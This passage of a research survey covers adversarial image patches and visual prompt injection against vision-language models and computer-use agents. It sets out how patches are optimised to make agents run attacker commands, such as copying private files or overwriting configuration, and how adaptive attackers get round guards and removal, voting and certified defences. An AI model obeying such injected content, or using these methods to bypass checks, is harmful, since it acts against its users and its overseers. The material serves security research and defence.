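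*Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) used a larger real vehicle, an autonomous prototype that took its commands from Dolphins. It left its intended route in 7 of 10 attacked runs and in none of 10 clean ones. The researchers fed digital noise directly into the camera input, so an attacker would need access to the vehicle's systems. None of these studies tested a printed patch on a full-size car driven by a VLM.

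## Patches on screens read by computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates a computer on its user's behalf. It takes a screenshot, has a VLM decide what to do next, carries out the decision as a click, a keystroke or a command, and then repeats the process. The VLM receives the user's request and everything visible in the screenshot, including advertisements, strangers' posts and the desktop wallpaper. Anyone who can get an image onto the screen can therefore show the model a patch without breaking into the computer.

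The agent's software affects a displayed patch, though ink, lighting and camera angles don't. The agent usually resizes the screenshot to suit its VLM. Many agents also run a screen parser, which finds text, buttons and icons, draws numbered boxes around them and lists them in words. The patch has to work despite these changes, even when other things on the screen move. The VLM's answer then goes to an action parser, which accepts only text in a set format, so one spelling mistake in the answer can stop an attack.

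### Malicious Image Patches

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents in a Windows test environment with Malicious Image Patches (MIPs). The attacker has the weights of the agent's VLM, which belongs to the open Llama 3.2 family, but controls only one picture on the victim's screen. The researchers tested one patch in the middle of the desktop wallpaper, covering about 14% of the screenshot, and another in a social media post, covering about 12%.

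The attack uses a text loss and changes each colour value in the picture by at most 25 of 255 levels. On the wallpaper, this limit shrinks towards the patch's corners and averages about 3 levels. The target text is a complete program, 33 or 52 tokens long, in the format the agent executes. One program exhausts the computer's resources, and the other opens a website the user didn't ask for.

Gradients can't pass through the screen parser, so Aichberger and colleagues run the parser first and optimise the patch on the screenshot with the parser's boxes already drawn. They place the patch in a region without boxes and check regularly that the parser still finds nothing there. They replace the resizing step with an approximation that gradients can pass through, and round the pixel values to whole numbers after every update.

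The optimisation stops when every token of the target has a probability above 99%. At exactly 99% per token, an agent that samples from the model's probabilities (temperature 1) would write the 33-token program 72% of the time (0.99^33) and the 52-token program 59% of the time. An agent that always picks the most likely token (temperature 0) would write both every time. Low temperatures therefore help the attacker, and the agent also needed them to navigate reliably.

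### What the patches generalise over

A patch optimised for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. At temperature 0, it also worked 57% to 100% of the time with new requests, but it never worked on a new screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues then optimised universal patches on every combination of 12 requests and 12 screenshots, which took 20,000 to 28,000 updates, compared with 600 to 3,000 for a patch optimised on one pair. The table gives the range of success rates for the universal patches. For the last row, they optimised a patch on three models and tested it on a fourth.

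| Test | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New requests and screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| The same, with a different screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| New screenshots, partway through a task | 42–67% | 38–45% |
| New VLM | 0% | 0% |

The patch in the last row worked at least 91% of the time on the three models used to make it. It didn't transfer to the fourth model, even though that model was the base version of the largest of the three, before its training to follow instructions.

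The patch stayed in the same place across screenshots, while the icons or the other posts varied. In the social media tests, the post with the patch always came first in the feed. The results therefore don't cover a user who scrolls or zooms.

Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the VLM output exactly the target text, assuming that the agent would then execute it. To test the attack partway through a task, they let the agent navigate to the website and then added the patch to prepared screenshots. They suggested that a patch could spread itself by making agents repost it, but left that for future work.

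### From text to a changed computer

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text produced by such an attack leads to real changes. They placed patches on web pages that agents visited during harmless tasks, then inspected the state of the virtual computer. Each patch measured 700 by 500 pixels, had a fixed position on the page, and differed from its starting image by at most about 32 brightness levels.

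The attacker had full access to each of the five open models and optimised patches for that model. There were 15 goals, such as copying private files, changing settings and stopping services. With two web pages and four harmless tasks, this made 120 cases per model and 600 in all. Liu and colleagues measured success at three points:

- Text (T-ASR): the model's output contains the whole target command.
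- Action (TAPR): the action parser turns the output into the intended steps, which are to open a terminal and enter the command.
- Effect (E2E-ASR): a check of the computer's final state finds the intended change, such as a copied file.

| Model | Text | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
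| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The models wrote the command in 507 cases. Just over half of these commands (282) became actions, and 43% of those actions (122) had the intended effect. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 full successes, and the other four models had an average full-success rate of 11.5%. UI-TARS wrote the complete command every time, but the attack never changed the computer as intended.

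The rates for MIPs measure what the model writes, as the text column does, so they are comparable only with that column. *MIRAGE* (2026), an attack on web agents, also checks the action stage and counts a success only if the agent picks the exact action and the exact button.

### Where the attempts fail

The models tended to fail in different ways. Aguvis often wrote explanations or incomplete commands that the action parser couldn't use. EvoCUA kept inspecting the page, UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself, and the Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task. Even a correctly parsed command could fail if the agent typed it into the wrong window, carried out the steps in the wrong order or lacked permission.

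Part of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0% may come from rendering, cropping and compression, which alter the patch before it reaches the model, rather than from the action parser. Liu and colleagues present all three rates as online results, but elsewhere they describe the text measure as offline. In their examples of failure at this stage, the model wrote the command in offline tests but produced only weak actions, such as a single click, in the real browser. Counting complete commands in the online output alone would separate the two causes.

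The attack depended on the patch's position. In a control experiment, the model wrote the target command in 11 of 12 trials with the patch in its original place, but in none of 96 trials across eight surrounding positions. Resizing the window or scrolling slightly could also shift the patch and make it fail. Attackers could optimise a patch over many positions, as they do for printed patches, but neither MIPs nor the patches in this study were optimised this way. The optimised content matters too, since random patterns didn't reliably produce the command and harmless pieces of web pages didn't trigger it.

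The choice of tasks may have helped the attacker. All four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, so the attack didn't have to make it open one. An agent that only had to read a page and answer a question might be harder to divert.

In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file for the attacker and then went back to the user's task. A user who checked only whether the agent had finished the task would have noticed nothing wrong.

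### What this means for commercial agents

Neither study tested a closed commercial agent. An attacker without the weights would have to rely on transfer, which failed for MIPs even between closely related models. A company that builds its product on an open model is more exposed, because the attacker can download the same model.

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) directly tested transfer to three commercial models. Each model had to answer questions about 100 scanned documents while the attacker tried to make it call a particular software tool with exact settings. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

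| Change to the image | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels optimised on open models (best of three methods) | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Written instruction | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Written text, adapted to the model | 47% | 47% | 85% |

The adapted text had a large advantage because the attacker could try up to 1,600 versions on the target model. The plain written instruction is a fairer comparison with the optimised pixels, and it did only slightly better than they did. ARE, one of the pixel methods, reportedly succeeded against closed models in its original tests on web agents but scored 0% here, so older results may not hold for newer models.

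These tests used documents instead of screens and required a long, exact output. A single wrong click can harm an agent's user, and causing one may be easier. Guo and colleagues' stop-sign patches, for example, did transfer to GPT-4o in many digital tests. The low rates for exact tool calls therefore don't show that commercial agents are safe from every kind of optimised patch.

The evidence that written attacks work is stronger for agents with commercial models. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an agent that can receive messages through a chat channel, and tried to make it overwrite its own configuration files. Text messages alone never succeeded with GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an image containing writing raised the rates to 90% and 100%, respectively, and one such attack also worked on a real OpenClaw agent. They don't report a test with the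 image alone, so it's unclear how much the combination contributed.

Injected instructions succeeded much less often in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attacks on computer use succeeded in 3.13% of chats overall, 1.1% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include chats in which the participant never submitted an attack, so they aren't comparable with the success rate of a finished patch.

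### Checking actions before they run

The MIPs study and *AgentHijack* both propose defenses, but neither measures how well they work. Aichberger and colleagues suggest a verifier that compares the agent's next action with the user's request without seeing the screen, so a patch can't mislead the verifier. They also suggest cropping, recompressing or blurring screenshots, although this could make the agent less accurate. In the meantime, they advise people to avoid such agents or run them on a virtual machine without sensitive data.

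The position test suggests another simple defence, which is to shift each screenshot slightly before the model sees it. This would probably stop the *AgentHijack* patches, but an adaptive attacker could optimise a patch to tolerate shifts. The same problem could arise with random masking and voting.

Liu and colleagues propose special restrictions on terminal commands, file copying, configuration changes and control of services. They also recommend running the agent in a sandbox and asking for extra confirmation before it changes the system. However, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) warn in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that people who see repeated security prompts start approving them without reading them.

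They also point out that the effect of a click depends on what is under the cursor. A verifier that can't see the screen may recognise a suspicious terminal command, but it can't tell from a click's coordinates whether the click will close a window or send a payment. If it can see the screen, the attacker can try to mislead it too.

DeAction is a guard of this second kind, which checks each proposed action against the screenshot and the user's task. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested it on pop-ups that had harmless wording but buttons that served the attacker. For an agent that saw only screenshots, DeAction cut the attack's success rate from 92.0% to 60.9%. The rate rose to 88.3% when the attacker had up to ten attempts per pop-up and could revise it using the guard's feedback. DeAction also raised false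 alarms in 5 of 60 harmless runs, and in 43 of 60 when the agent could read the page's code as well.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their attack pages. It stopped every attack that used the original pop-ups but wrongly flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups shown to the screenshot-only agent. All these tests used one open model and readable text, so they don't show how well either defence would detect a patch without words.

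### Keeping untrusted pixels from the planner

Another approach is to keep the agent's planner from seeing anything an attacker could have put on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a design in which the planner writes a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before any model looks at the screen. A second model then uses the screen to determine which branch applies. The design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks. A patch can't add a step to the plan, but it could make the second model choose a branch that suits the attacker.

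Seip and colleagues let the planner see part of the screen. Their system, SA-CUA, uses fixed rules and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen's contents, to identify the parts that only the operator of a trusted site or application can change. It masks almost everything else. A second, isolated model sees the whole screen and can extract a value from a masked area, such as an email address. The planner can't read that value or use it in a consequential action until the system has checked it against an independent trusted source. The system also blocks clicks and typing in masked areas.

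Seip and colleagues report that no attack succeeded. On one benchmark, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for an agent based on the earlier planning design, both using the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The attacks consisted of injected text, but masking should also stop an optimised patch from reaching the planner, provided the rules hide every image that a stranger could change. A patch could still make the isolated model extract a wrong value, which the later check would have to catch. The rules reportedly leaked no untrusted free text, but showing that they protect against patches would require the same measurement for images.

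## Defences against patches in multimodal systems

A defence can remove the patch from the image, compare the model's answers to several altered copies of the image, make the image encoder harder to mislead, or check the answer before a machine acts on it. Each approach assumes something about the patch, such as its size or appearance, and an attacker can try to make a patch that violates that assumption. Much of the evidence comes from object detectors and image classifiers, which don't process language.

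### Finding and removing the patch

Defences that remove patches rely on patches looking different from the rest of the picture. LGS detects sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, Jedi detects unusually dense detail, and SAC (Segment and Complete) uses a network trained on examples of patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared these and eight others under the same conditions. They made 94 kinds of patch with 13 attack methods, pasted them into photographs, and measured how well 11 detectors still found people.

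With no defence, the detectors' average precision was 30.7 out of 100. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard raised it to about 76, and the other six defences without a formal guarantee raised it to between 56 and 72. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a car or robot.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but the fewest attacks succeeded against NutNet. In a physical test with 30 printed patches, PAD removed the patches but sometimes mistook people for patches, and the detector then missed those people.

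The benchmark includes the natural-looking diffusion patches by Lin and colleagues. SAC raised the detectors' score against these patches only from 71.2 to 71.4, while PAD raised it to 84.6. Natural patches were also weaker attacks when no defence was used. Even with SAC, detectors scored lower against T-SEA, a conspicuous pixel patch (48.8), than against the natural patches (71.4).

Zheng and colleagues attribute the defences' poor performance to narrow training examples rather than a lack of fine detail in natural patches. Retraining SAC on the benchmark raised its score against the diffusion patches from 68.5 to 76.5 on test images. Against a cloak pattern absent from the training set, the score rose from 4.2 to 71.3. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 on the same cloak, so broader training doesn't reliably prepare a defence for new patches.

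Blacking out a region can also remove something useful. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, tried to avoid this by replacing suspicious pixels with newly generated ones. Their defence, DisPatch, works in four steps:

1. It divides the picture into a 32-by-32 checkerboard, and a diffusion model fills in the white squares using the black ones as context.
2. It repeats this with the colours reversed and joins the new squares into a complete regenerated picture.
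3. It compares the two pictures pixel by pixel and sorts the pixels into two groups, those that changed a lot and those that changed little.
4. It replaces the pixels that changed a lot with their regenerated versions and keeps the rest of the original.

DisPatch is based on the assumption that a diffusion model trained on clean photographs will reproduce ordinary content more faithfully than it reproduces a patch. Across three detectors and three kinds of attack, it raised mean average precision from 0.686 to 0.893, compared with 0.872 for PAD. Against Hu and colleagues' 2021 GAN patches, it raised YOLOv3's score from 0.707 to 0.840. A printed patch hid a person from YOLOv3 in 80% to 100% of frames without DisPatch and in 17% to 26% with it.

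On clean photographs, precision rose from 0.939 to 0.951, while average recall fell from 0.718 to 0.705. Ma and colleagues suggest that precision improved because the diffusion model and the detectors were trained on the same photo collection, which may not be true of a deployed system. Because DisPatch sorts pixels into two groups, it replaces part of every picture, even one without a patch. This did little harm to the detection of people, but a VLM may have to read a small label or count distant objects, and regenerated pixels could change its answer. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, during which a car at 85 km/h travels 7.6 metres.

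### Voting over altered copies

An optimised patch may depend on the exact values of its pixels, so random damage can disable it while the rest of the picture stays recognisable. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, using 300 attacked images that had fooled the target VLM. They set a random share of the patch's pixels to black (masking), swapped their colour channels, or replaced them with random colours. Masking worked most consistently and cut the attack's success rate to about 5%.

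The SmoothVLM defence masks a random 5% to 20% of the pixels across the whole picture, because the defender doesn't know where the patch is. It makes up to ten copies with different masks, has the VLM answer each one, and returns an answer from the majority. With ten copies, attacks on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but the answers recovered the meaning of the original ones in only 67.3% to 95.0% of cases.

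As published, the method sorts the answers by having a second language model compare each one with the attacker's target text, which a real defender wouldn't know. A deployed version would have to group the answers by meaning instead.

The effect of voting depends on s, the share of copies in which the attack survives. With 11 independent votes, the attack needs at least six:

Pr(attack wins) = sum over k from 6 to 11 of C(11, k) * s^k * (1 - s)^(11 - k)

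Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 11. If the attack survives in 30% of copies, it wins about 7.8% of votes. If it survives in 60%, it wins about 75%, so voting makes a strong attack more reliable. An odd number of copies avoids ties. With ten copies and a survival rate of 30%, about 10% of votes are tied. Sun and colleagues tested only even numbers of copies. Their algorithm counts a tie as a win for the attacker, but their probability formula counts it as a win for the defence.

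The random masks are independent, but every copy contains the same picture and the same patch. Suppose an attack survives in 5% of copies for half of all pictures and in 55% for the other half. The average is still 30%, but the attack almost never wins the vote on pictures in the first half and wins it 63% of the time in the second. Overall it wins 32% of the time, about as often as without voting. Researchers therefore can't predict how well voting works from an average survival rate, and they need to report the rate for each picture.

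Sun and colleagues warned that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to faint noise over the whole image, but it worked well against CrossMPI, which uses such noise.

### Strengthening the encoder

Adversarial training shows a model attacked images while it learns. For an image encoder, the aim is to

minimise the average of max L( E(x + δ) ), where no pixel of δ exceeds ε

The inner maximum finds the most harmful noise for the current encoder, and the outer step adjusts the encoder to withstand it. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes two versions of this training for CLIP. TeCoA trains the encoder to match an attacked image with the text vector of its correct label. FARE keeps the attacked image's vector close to the one the original encoder gives the clean image, so it uses no text.

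The hardened encoder takes no longer to run, but training it takes a lot of computation. The training also prepares the encoder for faint noise rather than patches, and Fu (2026) cautions in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* that such training may not protect against other attacks.

The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B as measured in *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026). VQA-v2 contains questions about photographs, and ImageNet-D contains generated pictures of objects. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels and did not use patches.

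| Defence | VQA-v2, clean | VQA-v2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| TeCoA | 78.7% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| FARE | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

On clean VQA-v2 questions, the hardened encoders TeCoA and FARE lowered accuracy by 7.5 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. PDA, which does not change the encoder, did best on these questions. With the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, however, both hardened encoders beat PDA on attacked ImageNet-D pictures.

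Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, defend robot models without retraining them. They switched a UADA patch on and off during simulated tasks. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into a large set of features, they found one feature that rose when the patch was on and fell when it was off. At run time, the defence weakens that feature only when a simple classifier detects a patch from the model's internal vectors.

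The gains were small. When the patch appeared ten times per run, π0.5's success rate rose from 26.0% to 32.4%, and when it appeared three times, the rate rose from 46.8% to 49.2%. SmolVLA, a smaller robot model, gained at most 1.4 points, and its success rate without an attack fell from 41.4% to 36.6%. The defence didn't change π0.5's success rate without an attack, but suppressing the feature all the time lowered it from 54.4% to 35.2%. When the defence had perfect information about when the patch was present, π0.5 succeeded in only 29.2% of the ten-appearance runs, compared with 32.4% with the imperfect classifier, so differences of about three points may be chance.

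### Checking the answer

Some defences compare the model's output with information that a patch can't change, such as a robot's joint readings, or ask the user to confirm a risky action. PDA, published in April 2026, checks whether the VLM gives consistent answers when the question varies. A language model that doesn't see the picture rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. The VLM answers all 15. The language model then combines the three answers for each version, and a majority vote among the five results picks the final answer.

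This raised the average time per picture from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds on LLaVA-1.5-13B. The fastest variant, which skips the simpler questions and can only choose from a fixed list of answers, took 5.5 seconds.

PDA relies on an attack losing its effect when the wording of the question changes. This is plausible for noise optimised on one question, but less so for a universal patch optimised over many. The encoder usually processes the image without the question, so the VLM receives the same altered image vectors with all 15 questions and may give 15 consistent wrong answers.

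Results on faint noise may not hold for patches. In tests by Xu and colleagues, JPEG compression raised accuracy on attacked VQA-v2 images from 45% to 68%. But according to Horiba and colleagues, earlier researchers found that it gave only limited protection against patch attacks on robot models.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker optimises the patch against the whole defended system. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker averages over them, as EOT does for viewing angles. The table shows what researchers have tested.

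| Defence | Local patches | Natural-looking patches | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine removal defences in the benchmark | Yes, on detectors | Yes | Yes, with mixed results |
| DisPatch | Yes, on detectors | Yes | Yes, but the attack became weaker |
| SmoothVLM | Yes, on VLMs | No | Yes, with limited computing |
| PDA | No, only faint noise | No | Yes, with faint noise |
| *Detect and Suppress* | Yes, on robot models | No | No |

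In the benchmark, adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC, and patches optimised to be smooth bypassed LGS. PAD held up well, and Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to compute. This protection is weak because an attacker can estimate gradients from queries instead. They give a more reassuring explanation for Jedi's robustness, which is that a patch without the dense detail Jedi looks for is also much less effective against the detector.

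Ma and colleagues tested DisPatch by adding a term to the attacker's loss that rewards a patch for looking the same after regeneration. Even at the lowest weight they tried, this term weakened the attack so much that YOLOv3's score with no defence rose from 0.498 to 0.761. With DisPatch, the score stayed at about 0.90. Fooling the detector and surviving regeneration clearly conflict, but lower weights might have balanced them better for the attacker. A more direct test would optimise the patch against the detector's output after DisPatch has repaired the image.

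Sun and colleagues optimised patches over random masks and found that almost none succeeded. The loss never fell to the level an attack needs, even after 8,000 rounds, which took about 50 minutes on one graphics card. They argue that averaging over more masks would take too much computation, but an attacker who plans to reuse a patch for months could run the optimisation for days.

In the adaptive test of PDA, an attacker who averaged over rewordings lowered VQA-v2 accuracy from 75% to 72%. Averaging over the simpler questions lowered it to 70%, but averaging over both lowered it only to 74%. An attacker who accounts for more of the defence's randomness should do at least as well, so the search probably missed stronger attacks. Ordinary attacks with four times as much noise also left the undefended model with 39% accuracy, which suggests they were far from full strength.

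### What a certificate proves

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the result for a given test image, whereas a failed attack shows only that one attempt didn't work. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) is a certified defence that works with any image classifier. It assumes a single square patch up to a set size, but the patch can be anywhere in the picture and look like anything.

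PatchCleanser covers one part of the picture at a time with a mask, using enough positions that at least one mask hides the whole patch. *PatchCURE* (2023), which builds on the method, gives the minimum size:

mask width = patch width + step between masks - 1

For an image 224 pixels wide and a patch up to 32 pixels wide, masks spaced 33 pixels apart must be 64 pixels wide. Six positions in each direction cover every possible patch, which makes 36 masks.

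If all 36 masked copies get the same label, PatchCleanser outputs that label. If they disagree, it takes each copy with a minority label and applies every mask again on top of the first. It outputs the minority label if all of that copy's doubly masked versions also get that label. If no minority label passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

Suppose the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. The copy in which a mask hides the patch is identical to a masked copy of the clean picture, so it gets the right label and keeps it under any second mask. A copy that still shows the patch may get a wrong label, but one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the right label, so the wrong label fails the test. The defence therefore returns the right label, either because that label is in the minority and passes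 the test or because it is in the majority and every minority label fails.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Earlier certified defences reached a clean accuracy of about 55%. The 62.1% is a lower bound on accuracy under any such attack, even if the attacker knows the defence fully. Certifying an image requires its correct label, so the figure applies to a labelled test set and doesn't guarantee the prediction for a new image. Most patches in the robot tests covered about 5% of the image, more than the 2% certified here.

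A certificate doesn't cover attacks that break its assumptions. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, raised YOLOv3's average precision from 32.2 to 69.2 against a single patch in the benchmark, while NutNet, which offers no guarantee, reached 87.4. When Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person in the picture, using ObjectSeeker lowered the average score of two detectors from 0.70 to 0.50. It also lowered Faster R-CNN's score on clean pictures from 0.963 to 0.886.

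### From one label to sentences and actions

Double masking depends on checking whether two labels match. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to classifiers that give one picture several labels, but these classifiers still make a yes-or-no decision on each label in a fixed list. A multiple-choice question to a VLM also has a fixed list of answers, so a certificate could apply there.

Free text is harder because two correct answers can use different words. If the defence required identical sentences, the answers for the masked copies of a clean picture would almost never match. If another language model judged whether the answers matched, the proof would also have to cover that model's mistakes. The masks can also change the correct answer. In the example above, two masks hide up to 16% of the picture, and they could cover one of the people a user asked the VLM to count.

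Running time is another obstacle. Xu and colleagues measured 4.5 seconds per answer for LLaVA-1.5-13B. At that speed, running the model on 36 masked copies one after another would take 162 seconds, even for a picture without a patch.

A robot would need the guarantee to hold throughout a task. In principle, the guarantee could carry over from one step to the next, because if the robot moved exactly as it would have without the patch, its next camera view would also differ only by the patch. But movements are numbers that rarely match exactly, so the defence would have to tolerate small differences. Those differences could add up until the robot reached a position that the proof didn't cover. A longer task is also less likely to be certified in full, because every decision has to meet the conditions for a certificate.

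### Signs that look ordinary

A removal defence may find nothing unusual in a printed sign with plain lettering, because the sign's colours, edges and shape can match those of a genuine one and the harm comes from its wording. Training on more examples wouldn't solve this, because a network that learned to remove such signs by their appearance would remove genuine ones too. The benchmark's patches were all made to fool object detectors, so its results don't show how often removal defences miss a readable sign. DisPatch might remove the words by accident, since the diffusion model has to guess the letters in the hidden squares, but it would do the same to a real warning.

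Voting doesn't help much either if the words stay readable in every copy. Large letters can still be read with 10% of their pixels missing, and rewording the question doesn't change the sign, so the attacker's answer may still win the vote.

PatchCleanser's masks hide a small sign just as they hide any other patch, so its guarantee covers signs within the size limit. But the guarantee means that no region of that size can determine the output. If replacing "stop" with "go" on a small sign can't change a car's decision, then the car can't respond to a real sign of the same size. Suppressing the encoder's reading heads has a similar drawback, so a machine that must follow some signs also needs a way to tell which instructions are legitimate.
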